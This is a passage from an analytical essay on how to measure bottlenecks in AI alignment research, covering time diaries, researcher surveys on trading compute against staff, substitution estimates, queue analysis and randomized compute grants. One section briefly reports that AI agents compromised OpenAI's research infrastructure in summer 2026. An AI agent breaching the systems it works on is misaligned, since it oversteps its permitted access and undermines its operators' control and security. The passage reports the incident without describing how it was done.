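- designing experiments and formulating hypotheses
- running and monitoring experiments
- analyzing results
- reading the literature
- designing systems
- meetings and collaboration
- setting up tools and infrastructure

Three more cover work with AI: directing coding assistants, reviewing what AI produces, and debugging its behavior or output.

Chan and colleagues consider the metric moderately feasible, though someone has to write the software and address employees' privacy concerns. They point out that time is an imperfect measure of productivity or quality, that it is hard to compare people with different skills and problems, and that a change in company priorities could shift the figures without any change in automation. The software also wouldn't record mental effort or thinking done away from the office.

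The categories suit the metric's purpose of tracking automation and human oversight, but they would need changes to help find a limiting stage. Formulating a hypothesis and designing an experiment share one category. Reviewing AI output covers both checking code, which belongs to building, and checking an analysis, which belongs to judging. Meetings could belong to any stage, and waiting has no category.

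*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), a METR trial, gives an idea of how much work accurate screen classification takes. People watched 143 hours of recordings of developers at work and labeled the developers' activity to within about ten seconds, using 27 categories. The labelers had to be good programmers, but they still had to guess when someone "appears to be thinking". METR planned to check one in ten of their submissions. It then excluded recordings that were partly broken, showed a developer breaking the trial's rules on AI use, or differed in length by more than 20 percent from the time the developer had reported, which left 84 hours.

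A short diary combined with random prompts is probably the best choice for a small alignment team. The prompts can show whether people misremember their days, the diary can record rare decisions, and existing records can settle particular disagreements, so nobody has to record every screen.

### Active work, waiting and rework

A project can stall while everyone assigned to it is busy with something else, so an audit has to track both the hours people work and the days the project takes.

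METR's 2025 trial asked developers to report only the time they spent working. If a developer waited three days for a review and then spent 20 minutes making changes, they were instructed to report 20 minutes. That is the right figure for the labor a task requires, but a study of delays should also record the three-day wait and who the reviewer was.

Waiting for AI makes researchers' time harder to record. In the 2025 trial, developers who could use AI spent about 4 percent of their time waiting for its output, and an observer could see them waiting. In METR's follow-up (2026), some developers found it hard to say how long a task had taken, because they often worked on an unrelated task while an agent ran. The simplest rule is to assign people's hours to whatever they are doing themselves and count the agent's running time only toward the length of the project.

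Rework is work that someone has to repeat or repair because of an earlier fault, and it can make the wrong stage look slow. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, with 60 spent on building, including 20 spent rebuilding a test that measured the wrong thing. A plain time record would suggest that the team needs faster engineers, but better design would have saved the 20 hours and let the team finish 25 percent more projects in the same time. Each entry for rework should therefore name the stage where the fault arose, if known. The 2025 trial had a separate label for cleaning up AI-written code, but many developers chose not to record small changes after a review, so the recordings probably missed some rework.

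These distinctions may matter more as agents improve. In a role-playing game about working with much stronger agents, METR (2026) found that players had no time to develop ideas before agents implemented them. Players spent all their time understanding results when tasks were easy for the agents, and checking the agents' work when tasks were hard. A game can't establish how real teams will behave, but this one suggests that a single "review" category would soon contain most of the working day.

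### When a large share of time indicates a limit

When the stages don't run in series, one of them can take almost no time and still limit everything.

Suppose each project needs 400 hours of work from junior researchers and four one-hour decisions from a senior researcher, who has only two hours a week for them. The team can't finish more than one project every two weeks, and five juniors working 40 hours a week are enough to reach that rate. Hiring three more wouldn't raise it. The decisions limit the team's output, but they take only 4 of the 404 hours in each project, or about 1 percent. A time record might still show all eight juniors as busy, since people waiting for a decision usually find something to do.

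However, a delay doesn't always reduce a team's output. If a one-hour decision holds up a project for a month but the juniors spend that month on another project of equal value, the first project finishes late and the team's throughput hardly changes. If they spend the month polishing graphs, or pursuing a direction that the senior researcher then rejects, the team has lost a month of work. The auditor therefore needs to know what people did while they waited.

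A stage can also take a large share of time without limiting throughput, because people spend time on what they enjoy. Ondrej Bajgar, another of the researchers in *What is it like doing AI safety work*, warned that writing code can feel productive when it isn't very useful. But some building time is also thinking time. One of Owen's interviewees argued that writing new code yourself, and seeing every decision it involves, is part of doing good research. Handing that work to an agent would shorten building but might make the results harder to interpret.

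Time records also can't measure the quality of a decision. A team that spends 5 percent of its time choosing questions may be choosing them efficiently or carelessly.

### A protocol for one team

Perez's phases lasted a month or more, so a two-week sample could easily fall when a whole team is building. A better plan is to record one randomly chosen week in each of six months. Everyone who works on the projects should take part, including managers and outside reviewers, whose few hours may matter most. For seven people, a diary that takes seven minutes a day would take about 25 hours, or 1.5 percent of their working time in those weeks. Three random prompts a day would produce 630 replies if nobody missed any.

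Each diary entry should cover a block of at least 15 minutes, with shorter entries for decisions that let a project continue or stop it. An entry needs only a few fields:

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Project | Its name, "several projects" or "none" |
| Stage | Choosing, formalizing, designing, building, running, judging, checking that the test measures the concern, writing up, steering the research program, or other |
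| Status | Active work, waiting or rework |
| Cause | What or whom the person is waiting for, or the stage that made rework necessary |
| AI | No AI, directing it, or checking its output |

Reading and meetings go under the stage they serve. For example, an hour spent reading to find a question counts as choosing, and a meeting about a surprising graph counts as judging. If nobody can say what a meeting was for, it can go under "other". The team should also keep a dated list of when each project enters and leaves a stage, so that waits between diary weeks are recorded.

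The categories need testing, because reasonable people will classify the same hour differently. Two people should independently assign stages to a random tenth of the entries, working from the descriptions alone. Simple agreement can look better than it is when one category is very common. Suppose both coders label 60 percent of the entries as building and 40 percent as something else. They would agree 52 percent of the time by chance. If they actually agree on 80 percent, Cohen's kappa, a standard measure that corrects for chance, is

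(0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58

That is only moderate agreement. The coders should discuss the entries they disagreed on, clarify the definitions and code a new sample. If they still can't separate two stages, such as formalizing and designing, the report should combine them.

The auditor should then compare each person's diary with their replies to the prompts and ask them about large differences. METR was able to drop doubtful records, but doing so in a small team might remove the only reviewer's data.

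The report should give total hours and mean shares for each stage, with active work, waiting and rework shown separately. It should also give the number of days projects spent in each stage and the amount of time nobody could classify. Medians can be useful, but not by themselves. If six people only build and one person only judges, the median share of time spent judging is zero, while the mean is 14 percent. Showing the spread between people would make this pattern obvious, but in a team that small it would also reveal how one person spent their time. Someone outside the management chain should therefore hold the raw entries, and the person who judges should agree to the breakdown before anyone else sees it.

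## Asking researchers to choose between more compute and more colleagues

Time records show where effort goes, but not what a team would achieve with resources it doesn't have. Researchers often have a good idea of this, but asking them to name their bottleneck doesn't reveal how much more of a resource they need or what they would give up for it. A researcher who answers "compute" may mean that the team should give up a colleague to get more of it, or only that yesterday's job is still waiting for a chip.

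The question can also limit the answers. In 2023, Justen, Base and Li asked 54 AI safety experts what talent the field was most bottlenecked by. The nineteen who replied most wanted more information security experts. Since the question was about talent, the answers don't show whether people were scarcer than compute.

### Setting up a trade

A more informative method is to offer people two resources and find what amounts of each they value equally. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, did this for money and time with 4,175 American professors. Each professor imagined a donor offering a choice of two grants. The first had a stated amount and lasted two to five years. The second lasted six to ten years, and the professor had to say what amount would make it equally attractive. Myers and Tham randomized the terms of the offer and ruled out ways to avoid the trade-off. For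 example, any unspent money would expire when the grant ended.

They estimated that professors would give up about $57,000 for an extra year, on a first grant averaging about $782,000. Professors valued a 1 percent larger grant more than three times as much as a 1 percent longer one. Asking them about bottlenecks might have shown that money mattered more than time, but not by how much.

An auditor can ask a respondent on an alignment team to choose how to spend a fixed budget for the next year, say $500,000, on compute, an engineer, a senior researcher, or independent evaluation of the team's results. The auditor then varies the amounts until the respondent can't choose between the options.

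Suppose a team would rather have one more researcher than $100,000 of compute, would rather have $400,000 of compute than the researcher, and can't decide at $200,000. The researcher would cost $500,000, including overheads. If both options add the same value V to the team's research, the value of a dollar of compute relative to a dollar of hiring is

(V / $200,000) / (V / $500,000) = 2.5

An extra dollar spent on compute is therefore worth 2.5 times as much as one spent on hiring. This holds only for roughly the next $200,000, because the team would run its most useful experiments first.

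The better purchase still may not be the input with the higher output elasticity. Suppose the same team already spends $3 million on six researchers and $1 million on compute. One percent more compute costs $10,000 and is worth as much as $25,000 of hiring, so compute is the better buy. But one percent more staff means $30,000 of hiring, so staff has the higher elasticity.

Before recommending a purchase, the auditor should also find out why a team with a ratio of 2.5 hasn't already moved money from hiring to compute. A grant may pay only for salaries, or the team may have misjudged one of the values.

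"$200,000 of compute" needs a definition too. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues report in *$100K or 100 Days* that in 2024 a machine with eight Nvidia A100 chips cost less than $200,000 to buy, but about $650,000 to reserve from Amazon for five years. So $200,000 would have bought the machine or rented it for about 18 months at that rate. A survey should offer hours on a named chip and include the price.

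### What the surveys have found

No published survey appears to have asked alignment researchers to trade compute against staff. The closest is *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking*, in which a blogger asked readers with experience in AI alignment to value various goods relative to one extra technical researcher graduating from a training program such as MATS. The blogger kept 50 of the 61 responses, mostly rejecting people who had failed a comprehension check. The median answer for one good, $1 million in the hands of a capable grantmaker, implied that a researcher was worth $125,000. The other goods included journalists, academics and think tanks, but apparently not compute.

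The blogger warned that the median hid a wide range of estimates. Still, exchange rates are useful because people can check what they imply. One commenter calculated a list of implications, including that an academic was worth five typical technical researchers and that an extraordinary researcher was worth more than an entire new organization. The commenter thought a couple of the implications on the list sounded very wrong.

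In mid-2022, before ChatGPT was released, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) ran a much larger survey of AI researchers in general. It published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*. A later paper, *Resource Democratization* by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024), reports 410 complete and 123 partial responses from researchers in the United States. Two thirds of those who finished the survey worked in academia.

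In the most relevant question, respondents imagined that the budget of their current or most recent AI project had doubled and named their first spending priority. Fifty-two percent would first hire researchers, programmers or engineers. About a fifth would buy compute, and a similar share would collect or clean data. Respondents had also rejected and abandoned projects more often for lack of data or available researchers than for lack of compute.

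Another question in the same survey produced the opposite ranking. When asked which resources they would like the government to provide, 268 respondents chose compute and 148 chose technical staff. Gelles and colleagues suggest that respondents may have pictured outsiders they hadn't vetted. If so, they had different staff in mind than in the other question, where they pictured colleagues they would choose themselves.

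The doubled-budget question comes close to asking researchers to choose between compute and colleagues, but it doesn't measure how much of one they would give up for the other. Doubling a $40,000 budget won't pay for an engineer, while doubling a $4 million budget will pay for several. Respondents might also spend anywhere from a tenth of the new money to all of it on their first priority. The survey is good evidence that most American AI researchers in 2022 did not see compute as their main constraint, but weak evidence about alignment researchers in 2026, many of whom study much larger models.

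Newer surveys are smaller and don't include a choice between compute and colleagues. In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic AI researchers, most of them PhD students, and 66 percent rated their satisfaction with their computing clusters at 3 out of 5 or lower. A researcher who dislikes their cluster can still prefer another colleague to a better cluster.

*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports on the personality, moral values and opinions on the field of about 125 alignment researchers. Respondents generally doubted that alignment research was on track or covered enough approaches, but neither view implies a preference between more compute and more colleagues. When asked to predict their community's views, respondents predicted its favorite research directions well but overestimated how much it valued high intelligence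 by a factor of about 2.5. It is therefore safer to ask researchers what would help their own team than what the field needs.

For people who test models for dangerous behavior, the main problem may be access to the models, which a choice between compute and staff leaves out. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), testers complained about the cost of compute, but also about getting days instead of weeks with a model before its release and sharing a single connection that quickly reached its usage limit. More compute wouldn't help a team that has reached that limit. These reporters' interviews show that the problem exists, but not how common it is.

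### A 900-fold increase in labor

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. In March 2024, each considered a scenario in which their company replaced every employee with 30 AI copies that had the same skills but thought 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in cognitive labor. The copies would run on separate compute, and compute for experiments would keep growing at its recent rate.

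Most of the five thought the time needed to run experiments would become the main constraint. One expected ten years of progress on AI capabilities to take four or five years, while another expected 60 years of progress to take three. Their estimates of the speedup from using the extra labor to run experiments at smaller scales ranged from 5 percent to tenfold.

These answers don't show that compute was scarcer than labor in 2024. In the earlier model with equal weights and an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, compute and labor limit output equally at the start, yet 900 times the labor almost exactly doubles output, in line with the most cautious of the five. Someone could therefore expect 900 times the labor to only double output and still, without contradiction, want to hire another researcher.

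The interview script also biased answers toward compute. Interviewers told people to assume that labor was not scarce, then asked what bottlenecks had stopped the project from going even faster. A parallel question would have been about the company with 900 times the compute and its existing staff.

Two interviewees did comment on current conditions. One said compute was already a bottleneck because experiments were waiting to run. The other thought finetuning used little compute and was limited more by talent. The second comment may be more relevant to alignment, since projects like the one on insecure code rely on finetuning. But Forethought asked only about capabilities research and recruited all five interviewees through existing professional networks.

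### Why sincere answers can mislead

People tend to ask for what they personally lack. In the CSET survey, the respondents who used the most compute worried most about having enough and more often made it their top budget priority. They may have been right about their own projects, but a funder who surveyed only them would conclude that the whole field needed more compute.

The answer can also depend on how a new colleague would affect the researcher personally, for example by being good company or competing for credit. *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (Bertolotti, Myers and Tham, 2025) estimated that the median professor would give up only 10 cents of salary for a dollar of research funding. That figure reflects the funding's value to the professor, which may be much less than its value to science. Asking researchers to trade one research input for another keeps their salaries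 out of the question, but they may still favor whichever makes their own work more pleasant.

Low demand for compute can also result from an earlier shortage. One of CSET's respondents wanted more compute but was "intentionally choosing the projects where I'm not blocked by these things". This person might truthfully say that extra compute is worth little to the current project, even if a different project would benefit greatly from it. The auditor should therefore ask for two values, one for the current project and one for the project the person would have chosen if the extra compute had already been available.

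Managers and staff may disagree because they see different parts of the work. An engineer sees experiments waiting for chips, while the manager may see finished experiments that nobody has assessed and may know how many hours of senior time it took to train the last new hire. Neither can judge the value of both resources well on their own, so the survey should include both groups and ask what each has seen.

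All these answers are also hypothetical. A funder could make the choice real by promising to give a few randomly selected teams whichever option they prefer. Myers and Tham considered a field experiment too expensive for their own question, since the median grant in their population was $300,000 over three years. The added cost would be much lower for a funder that already plans to give away both cash and computing credits.

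### A model questionnaire

The questionnaire should begin with the same instructions for everyone:

*A donor will add one resource to your team for the next 12 months. The rest of your budget stays the same, and you can't sell, save or exchange the gift. Judge each option by how much it would add to your team's output of findings that outsiders later confirm, giving more weight to important ones.*

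A comprehension check should follow, for example asking whether the team could use the compute money for salaries. Seven questions are then enough:

1. Rank these by how much they would help: $500,000 of compute, $500,000 of engineers' time, $500,000 toward a senior researcher, and $500,000 of independent evaluation of your results.
2. The donor offers one more researcher, already trained, who would share your existing compute. Would you prefer the researcher or $X of compute?
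3. Answer question 2 again with an engineer, then a senior researcher, then $500,000 of independent evaluation in place of the researcher.
4. Answer question 2 again with five researchers.
5. Suppose you had known about the extra compute before choosing your current project. What would you be working on, and how would your answer to question 2 change?
6. What would your team do first with the option you ranked highest, and what would hold it up next? Would something not listed, such as better access to a model, help more?
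7. Who employs you, what is your role and research area, how much compute did you use last year, and do you control a budget?

In question 2, X should start at a random amount between $50,000 and $2 million, because people's answers often drift toward the first number they see. The amount doubles whenever the respondent prefers the researcher and halves whenever they prefer the compute, until the preference switches. One more question, using an amount between the last two, then narrows the estimate. Some people will say that no amount of compute could replace a colleague, so the survey should include that as an answer.

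Question 3 checks whether the answers are consistent. If someone values a researcher at $200,000 of compute and a senior researcher at $400,000, they should be roughly indifferent between one senior researcher and two others. If they aren't, the auditor should ask why before using either number. Question 4 shows whether the exchange rate changes with scale. A person who wants $200,000 of compute in place of one researcher but only $500,000 in place of five expects the value of each additional researcher to fall quickly.

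### Analyzing disagreement

The auditor should first convert each answer into the value of a dollar of compute relative to a dollar of hiring, using the cost of a researcher at that person's employer. Ordinary averages distort such ratios. If one person answers 4 and another answers 0.25, the first favors compute as strongly as the second favors hiring, but their average is 2.1, which makes compute look more valuable. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, gives 1. If some respondents refuse every trade, the median is better because it can include them.

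Differences between employers may really be differences between research areas. Suppose that 40 people answer an invented survey, and everyone in the same research area gives the same ratio:

| Research area | At AI companies | At nonprofits | Value of compute relative to hiring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training experiments | 16 people | 4 people | 3.0 |
| Theory | 4 people | 16 people | 0.5 |
| Geometric mean for the employer | 2.1 | 0.7 | |

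Within each area, company and nonprofit researchers value compute equally, although in the bottom row company researchers appear to value it three times as highly. A funder who saw only that row might send people to nonprofits and compute to companies, even though the four nonprofit researchers running training experiments need compute as much as their counterparts at companies.

Managers are best compared with staff on their own team, who share their employer and usually their research area. For each team, the auditor can divide the manager's ratio by the geometric mean of the staff's ratios. If the result is about one third in most teams, managers consistently value compute less than their staff do. The ratios don't show who is right, but the answers to question 6 may help. If the staff would use more compute to run experiments that nobody has time to assess, the manager probably has the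 better case.

Small samples limit how finely an auditor can divide respondents into groups. Justen and colleagues compared technical and governance specialists among their 19 respondents, but warned that the differences might not mean much. Suppose individual answers typically vary by a factor of three around their group's center. With ten people in each of two groups, chance could produce a 2.5-fold gap. With 100 in each, a gap above about 1.4-fold would be unusual. A survey of one alignment team can therefore reveal large disagreements worth investigating, but reliable comparisons by employer, seniority and research area would need several hundred people.

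## Inferring scarcity from spending, waiting and interruptions

An organization that buys compute can't spend the same money on hiring, so its spending reflects real choices rather than the hypothetical ones in a survey. Delays and sudden interruptions are also evidence, because they show what a research program can't easily do without.

### Estimating substitution from prices

Whitfill and Wu used spending to estimate how easily AI companies can replace researchers with research compute, or the reverse. They assume that a company buys whichever mix of the two gets a given amount of research done most cheaply. If compute becomes cheaper relative to researchers, the company will buy more compute per researcher, and the size of the shift depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ. Their substitution formula then implies

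ln(K/H) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. If wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with a σ of 2 will buy four times as much compute per researcher. With a σ of 0.5 it will buy 1.4 times as much, and with a σ of zero it won't change the mix at all.

The regression uses 27 firm-years (one company in one year) from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job postings and Glassdoor. The regression allows for lasting differences between companies, so the estimate comes from how each company changed over time. It gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labor strong substitutes.

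The second version of the regression uses the number of experiments near the size of a company's largest models instead of raw compute. It also includes the log of training compute, and the estimated σ is −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more large experiments.

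The same purchases can support both answers. Suppose that over several years a company's wages stay the same while the price of compute halves. By the end, its largest model needs 10 times as much training compute, and the company buys 8 times as much research compute per researcher.

| | Counting raw compute | Counting experiments near the size of the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Price of one unit | Halves | Rises 5-fold |
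| Units per researcher | Rise 8-fold | Fall by 20% |
| Implied σ | 3.0 | 0.14 |

In the first column, the company responds to a modest price cut by buying far more compute, so compute must be a good replacement for researchers. In the second, the price rises fivefold and the company barely cuts back, so it must have no good replacement for large experiments. The real data follow the same pattern, with compute becoming much cheaper relative to wages and the price of a near-frontier experiment rising faster than wages.

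The main weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no direct measure of research compute. A news report put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that ratio to every company in every year. They call research compute their coarsest variable and warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong, since a constant ratio implies that the number of frontier experiments never changed.

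The algebra makes the problem look worse, because if research compute is always a third of training compute, then training compute appears on both sides of the second regression. Subtracting it from both sides leaves an equation that relates headcount to prices and training compute. The −0.10 therefore reflects how headcounts moved and contains no independent information about research compute. Whitfill and Wu defend the second version by arguing that adding training compute shouldn't have changed the estimate if the first version were right. I don't find this persuasive, because they built the quantity they were explaining from training compute.

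The ratio is uncertain. It probably comes from figures in Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, which are $3 billion for "compute to train models" and $1 billion for "research compute amortization". Epoch notes that the meaning of this split isn't entirely clear. In a separate estimate for the same year, Epoch put OpenAI's spending on R&D compute at around $5 billion, with only about $500 million going to the final training runs of released models. If only those final runs count as training, research compute was about nine times training compute. An error of the same factor every year would be harmless because it would change only the constant in the equation, but an error that drifted over the decade could bias both estimates.

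The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu handled the data. It fell to 1.49 when they used only data from 2020 onward, and to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices differently. A value below 1 means that a shortage of compute caps output, though Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar. Writing later with Cunningham and others, they called the findings "inconclusive".

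### What an alignment version would need

σ describes how the limit moves when the mix of inputs changes, so even a precise estimate of it wouldn't identify the limiting input today. Each input's share of spending is more useful for that. Cunningham and colleagues use a measure of research effort that doubles when all inputs double, and show that when an organization minimizes its costs, each input's output elasticity equals its share of the budget. If an extra dollar of compute added more research than an extra dollar of hiring, the organization would move money to compute until both added the same amount. At that point, one percent more of an input with twice the budget share adds twice as much research.

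Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59 to 75 percent of research spending at leading AI companies. Their central figure of 67 percent gives compute an elasticity of about 0.67 and labor about 0.33, which would make compute the limiting input. If the companies have misjudged their needs, though, these shares measure only their beliefs.

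Many alignment teams can't make this choice. Some grants pay only for salaries, cloud credits can't pay an engineer, and a safety team inside a company may get whatever chips its managers assign. A team that spends 90 percent of its money on salaries might badly want compute and have no way to buy it. An alignment version of the study would therefore need several facts about each team in each quarter:

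- the hours and cost of research labor, with researchers and engineers separate
- the compute used for alignment experiments, apart from the compute used to run AI agents as research assistants
- the price the team paid for compute, including any discounts or free credits
- the size of the models it studied and of the largest models it could have studied
- whether it could exchange money for compute, and up to what limit

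It would also need teams that faced different prices at the same time. When chip prices fall for everyone at once, the effect of the price is hard to separate from the effects of other changes that year.

Chan and colleagues propose tracking compute as a percentage of all AI R&D spending, which they rate highly feasible because companies already record R&D costs for budgets and taxes. But ordinary accounts don't list alignment separately, and someone would have to decide how to divide the cost of a training run that makes a model both more capable and more honest. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish their spending on experimental compute by domain, which could include alignment. They found no data on how much companies spend running AI models for research.

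### Queues and Little's law

A dated list of when projects enter and leave each stage becomes a queue record once it also shows when someone started on the work. The simplest way to analyze such records is Little's law, which the operations researcher John Little proved in 1961:

items waiting = arrival rate × average wait

If 4 experiments finish each week and the number awaiting review holds steady at 12, Little's law gives an average wait of 12/4 = 3 weeks. The law holds for any review order, so reviewing urgent results first changes which experiments wait longer but not the average wait, as long as urgent and ordinary results take equally long to review. An auditor can therefore estimate the average wait from these two counts, without tracking individual experiments.

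Suppose that, week after week, 4 experiments finish but the reviewer assesses only 3. The queue grows by one a week, and a new arrival behind 12 others waits 4 weeks instead of the 3 it would wait if the reviewer assessed 4 a week. Review limits the team's output in this case.

When a queue is long but steady, reviews are keeping up with arrivals. Faster reviewing would shorten the wait, but throughput would stay at 4 a week because only 4 experiments arrive. In a standard model with one reviewer, random arrivals and reviews of varying length, a reviewer who can handle about 4.3 experiments a week will have an average of 12 waiting. Raising that capacity to 5 would cut the average wait from three weeks to about four working days.

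The exception is a team whose researchers are submitting less work than they could. They may need one result before they can design the next experiment, or they may have stopped submitting work because nobody reviews it. Faster reviewing would then also increase the amount of work submitted. The auditor can check whether researchers started more experiments in the weeks after the queue was short.

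### What the work is waiting for

A wait shows that something is missing, and the remedy depends on what it is. Four causes are worth recording separately:

| Waiting for | Dates to record | What supports this explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | When a run was ready and when it started | All the suitable chips are busy |
| Staff | When a result was ready and when someone began to assess it | Everyone qualified has other work |
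| Model access | When the team asked for access and when it could use the model | Staff and chips are free, but the team can't run the model or has reached a usage limit |
| Approval | When the team submitted a request and when it got a decision | The decision takes an hour of work after weeks in an inbox |

A long wait for one resource can also conceal a shortage of another. A project that waits six weeks for approval and then one day for chips might have waited five weeks for chips if the approval had come immediately. The team should record every missing item from the start, and the date each becomes available.

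Request counts alone are hard to interpret. OpenAI reports a decline in daily posts to one of its main internal channels for technical support, and one team has stopped holding office hours for researchers who need help. OpenAI says this is because AI agents have become good at this kind of troubleshooting. But in Little's law, posts per day are only the arrival rate. To know how much waiting has fallen, we would also need the number of unanswered questions or the time it takes to get an answer.

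### Are institutions the main obstacle?

The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* is largely about the third and fourth kinds of wait, although its argument is broader. It criticizes what it calls the "big" claim for automated alignment research, that more capable AI will make alignment research more productive, so that progress on safety keeps pace with the risks. Some researchers and forecasters have concluded from this claim that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that useful automation depends on institutional capacity, and that structural barriers are the main bottleneck. If that is right, and institutions take years to build, waiting for the critical period would be a serious mistake.

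Testing the argument requires a narrow definition of "structural". Otherwise, every shortage counts as structural, since some institution could always have hired another reviewer or bought another chip. I would call a barrier structural if changing a rule, a contract or an allocation would let the work go ahead with the people, chips and knowledge already available.

Suppose an organization gives its researchers much better AI agents and changes nothing else. If the big claim is right, the number of checked findings should rise roughly in line with the agents' abilities. If the structural account is right, work should instead pile up waiting for approvals and access requests. Bowkis and colleagues, who blame tasks that are hard to supervise, would expect reviewers to accept flawed work even in a well-run organization where they had plenty of time. An auditor could separate the last two explanations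 by removing the delays and adding some studies with known errors to the review queue.

The closest evidence is mixed. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure. Structural barriers evidently didn't prevent this work, and the limits its authors stress are about measurement, which fits the view of Bowkis and colleagues better. But they also say that benchmarks must be curated again for each model as the tasks become too easy, so a more capable model creates more work for the people who maintain them. They also suspect that their 28 human participants, who had all published work on the relevant failure, may have had less incentive, less time and fewer resources than researchers at leading AI companies. If so, part of the difference between researchers comes from their institutions,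 though the study didn't test this.

The case against the claim that alignment progress will keep pace with capabilities is fairly strong, because one essential step that doesn't speed up is enough to prevent it. Showing that structural barriers are the *principal* bottleneck is harder. It requires comparing the gain from removing them with the gain from better AI or more reviewers, and no alignment team appears to have published the queue records needed for this comparison.

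### OpenAI's summer restrictions

The effects of OpenAI's restrictions on its own research in summer 2026 show how compute moves when one use of it becomes difficult. On July 20, after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company shut down a service it used for training, then restored it with significant new restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Compute for this kind of training fell sharply while teams rebuilt their workflows.

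On August 7, OpenAI required more secure research environments for the Astra model because of early evidence that it might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week, GPU allocation to Astra-class models fell a further 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the fall.

These percentages imply that the other models started with about 2.9 times as many GPUs as Astra. Astra therefore started with about a quarter of the total, which fell by only about 2 percent. The figures cover only the reinforcement learning workloads that OpenAI analyzed. The starting point was also unusual, because most of Astra's compute between July 20 and August 6 went to testing safety and security improvements.

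OpenAI concludes that compute under new controls "remains valuable and flexible", and the data show that teams quickly found other uses for it. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* agrees that the compute is flexible but adds that the figures come from a company that wanted its restriction to work.

But GPU allocation is an input, so a steady total doesn't show that research output held steady. Before August 7, researchers could have asked to use the same chips for other models but were using them for Astra, which suggests that they expected to learn more from it. The loss depends on how much less they learned after switching. Suppose output had been proportional to chips and equally valuable on every model. If the redirected chips were just as productive in their new use, output would have fallen by about 2 percent. If they were half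 as productive, it would have fallen by 9 percent, and if the new work was worthless, by 15 percent.

OpenAI's record number of experiments per experimenter that August doesn't settle the matter either. Smaller models allow more experiments on the same chips, so a switch away from Astra could have raised the count while lowering the value of each experiment.

The loss might be larger or smaller for alignment research. A team studying a fault that appears only in the strongest models can't make much use of chips that run weaker ones, while a team developing a new monitoring method might lose almost nothing. OpenAI's data don't separate these two kinds of team. They also don't isolate the effect of compute, because the July restrictions took up researchers' time as well as their chips.

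A better study of an interruption would compare affected teams with similar teams that kept working normally. If affected teams fell from 10 checked findings a quarter to 7, while the others fell from 10 to 9, the interruption would account for about two of the three lost findings. The comparison would have to last several months, because a finding in the week after an interruption starts probably comes from experiments run before it.

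### Granting compute at random

Interruptions aren't designed as experiments, and they often change several things at once. A funder that gives out compute can run a cleaner test. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers and measuring how much innovation each achieves. Cunningham and colleagues would randomize labor too, but consider that expensive. As cheaper substitutes, they suggest supplying AI labor instead of human labor, or surveying managers about what they would achieve with twice as much of each input.

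Random assignment matters because compute tends to go to people who were already likely to succeed. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) examined 5,889 papers and found that greater access to GPUs correlated with more citations and higher acceptance rates at eight conferences. Compute may have improved the papers, but strong research groups also get compute more easily.

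A precedent from medical research is the modified lottery that New Zealand's Health Research Council began using in 2013 to fund some research. Reviewers drew up a shortlist, and a random draw determined who on it received funding. *The impact of winning funding on researcher productivity*, by Barnett, Blakely and colleagues, used the lottery to compare winners with losers, following 88 researchers for an average of 3.8 years.

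An alignment funder could do the same with cloud credits. Reviewers would reject weak applications and teams that couldn't use the compute, and a lottery would then choose among the rest. If the funder wanted every shortlisted team to benefit, it could stagger the grants, with a random third starting immediately, another third after six months and the last third after a year. Teams still waiting would serve as the comparison group. But they might postpone experiments until their credits arrived, which would make the grants look more effective than they were. Recording when each team plans and starts its experiments would help reveal such delays.

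Giving some teams compute, some an extra engineer, some both and some neither would also show whether the effect of each input depends on the other. Suppose teams with neither produce 4 checked findings a year, teams with doubled compute produce 4.4, teams with doubled staff produce 4.8, and teams with both produce 6.5. Labor is then more limiting, since doubling it raises output by 20 percent, while doubling compute raises it by 10 percent. If the two effects were independent, they would multiply to give 4 × 1.1 × 1.2, or about 5.3 findings. A result of 6.5 would mean that each input raises output more when the team has plenty of the other, as happens when σ is below 1.

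Sample size is a serious obstacle. If teams averaged about 4 findings a year and differed only by chance, a trial would need about 70 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 4 to 5. The Alignment Project funded only 60 projects. Following teams for two years would halve the number needed. Differences in skill between teams would raise it again, although comparing each team with its own earlier output would remove some of that variation.

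Besides counting findings, the funder should have them graded by people who don't know which teams won credits. Each team should report how much compute it used from every source, because a team that receives credits may stop buying its own compute and spend the savings on staff. Queue records could also explain a disappointing result. If the grants shorten the wait for chips and lengthen the wait for review without producing more findings, review is probably the limiting stage. Teams that leave most of their credits unspent weren't short of compute.

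Ho and Whitfill warn that some questions need experiments at the scale of the largest training runs, which very few organizations can afford. Ordinary cloud credits wouldn't cover those experiments, and they can't buy access to a model its developer keeps private. A company could still run a smaller trial internally by randomizing the order in which its alignment teams get priority on the cluster or access to a new model.

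## Tracking how AI assistance changes the mix of tasks

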